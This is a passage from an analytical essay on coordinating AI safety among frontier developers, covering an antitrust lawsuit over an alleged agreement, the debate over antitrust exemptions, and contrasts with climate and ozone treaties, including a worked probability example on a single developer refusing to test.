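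Unusually for such a case, most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public, mainly Amodei's essay and his rivals' endorsements of it. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had met regularly since July. The plaintiffs concede that their case is weaker because the alleged agreement has not yet visibly affected products.

As of 3 October, the companies had not responded to the suit and the court had not certified a class, so the suit did not yet cover other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

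Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

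The request for an antitrust exemption was not popular. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, speaking personally, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worries that the two would protect established companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

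Antitrust experts also mostly oppose an exemption, but many think the companies need guidance. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is a survey of specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group. The most common view in it was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation if the agencies explain how they will apply it. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Other contributors preferred a standards organisation or direct regulation of AI. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

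One contributor was more doubtful and cited a Supreme Court case from 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court ruled that public safety did not justify suppressing competition. An agreement to delay AI models until they are safer could fail in court for the same reason.

The legal risk therefore differs across the four levels of adoption. Developers can probably share test methods, and each can hire its own evaluators. Agreeing to hold models back is much riskier. According to Huamani, even the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, so Anthropic's six-week delay is not the kind of conduct they object to.

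A cascade is easier to defend legally than the joint start that a coordination problem may require. A developer that starts testing because it has seen three rivals do so has made no agreement with anyone, and American courts generally allow competitors to copy each other independently. If the court decides that a public proposal and several public endorsements amount to an agreement, even a promise to delay a model if rivals do the same could become risky. The White House's involvement in the September accord makes a federal case against its signatories less likely, but it doesn't by itself stop private lawsuits.

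### Where AI differs from the climate

*Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter. The smaller number of parties should make an agreement on AI more effective. In the treaty example, a stable agreement had four members however many countries existed. An agreement of that size would achieve very little among nearly 200 countries, but it would cover most of an industry with six AI developers.

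AI also develops faster than treaties. The Montreal Protocol took 16 months to come into force and 22 years to include every country, and frontier developers release several generations of models in much less time. Company leaders can agree within a day, as they did in September, but companies can also leave an agreement quickly. The American banks took only a month to leave an alliance that had taken years to build.

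Cheating on an AI agreement is harder to detect than cheating on the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that one of the banned chemicals was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A skipped safety test leaves no comparable trace that outsiders can detect. Embedded evaluators could discover that a test was skipped, but only if the developer chooses to let them in. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

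A single defector may also do more damage to an agreement among AI developers than to a climate agreement. Greenhouse gases add up, so a country that refuses to cut its emissions reduces the benefit of an agreement roughly in proportion to its size. But accidents with AI may work similarly. Suppose each of six developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster if it tests and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. The chance of at least one disaster is 74 percent if nobody tests, 11 percent if everyone does, and 28 percent if one developer refuses. The other five still achieve about three-quarters of the possible reduction.

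Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, as does someone ordering dangerous DNA. A single capable open-weight model could undo most of what the other five developers achieve.
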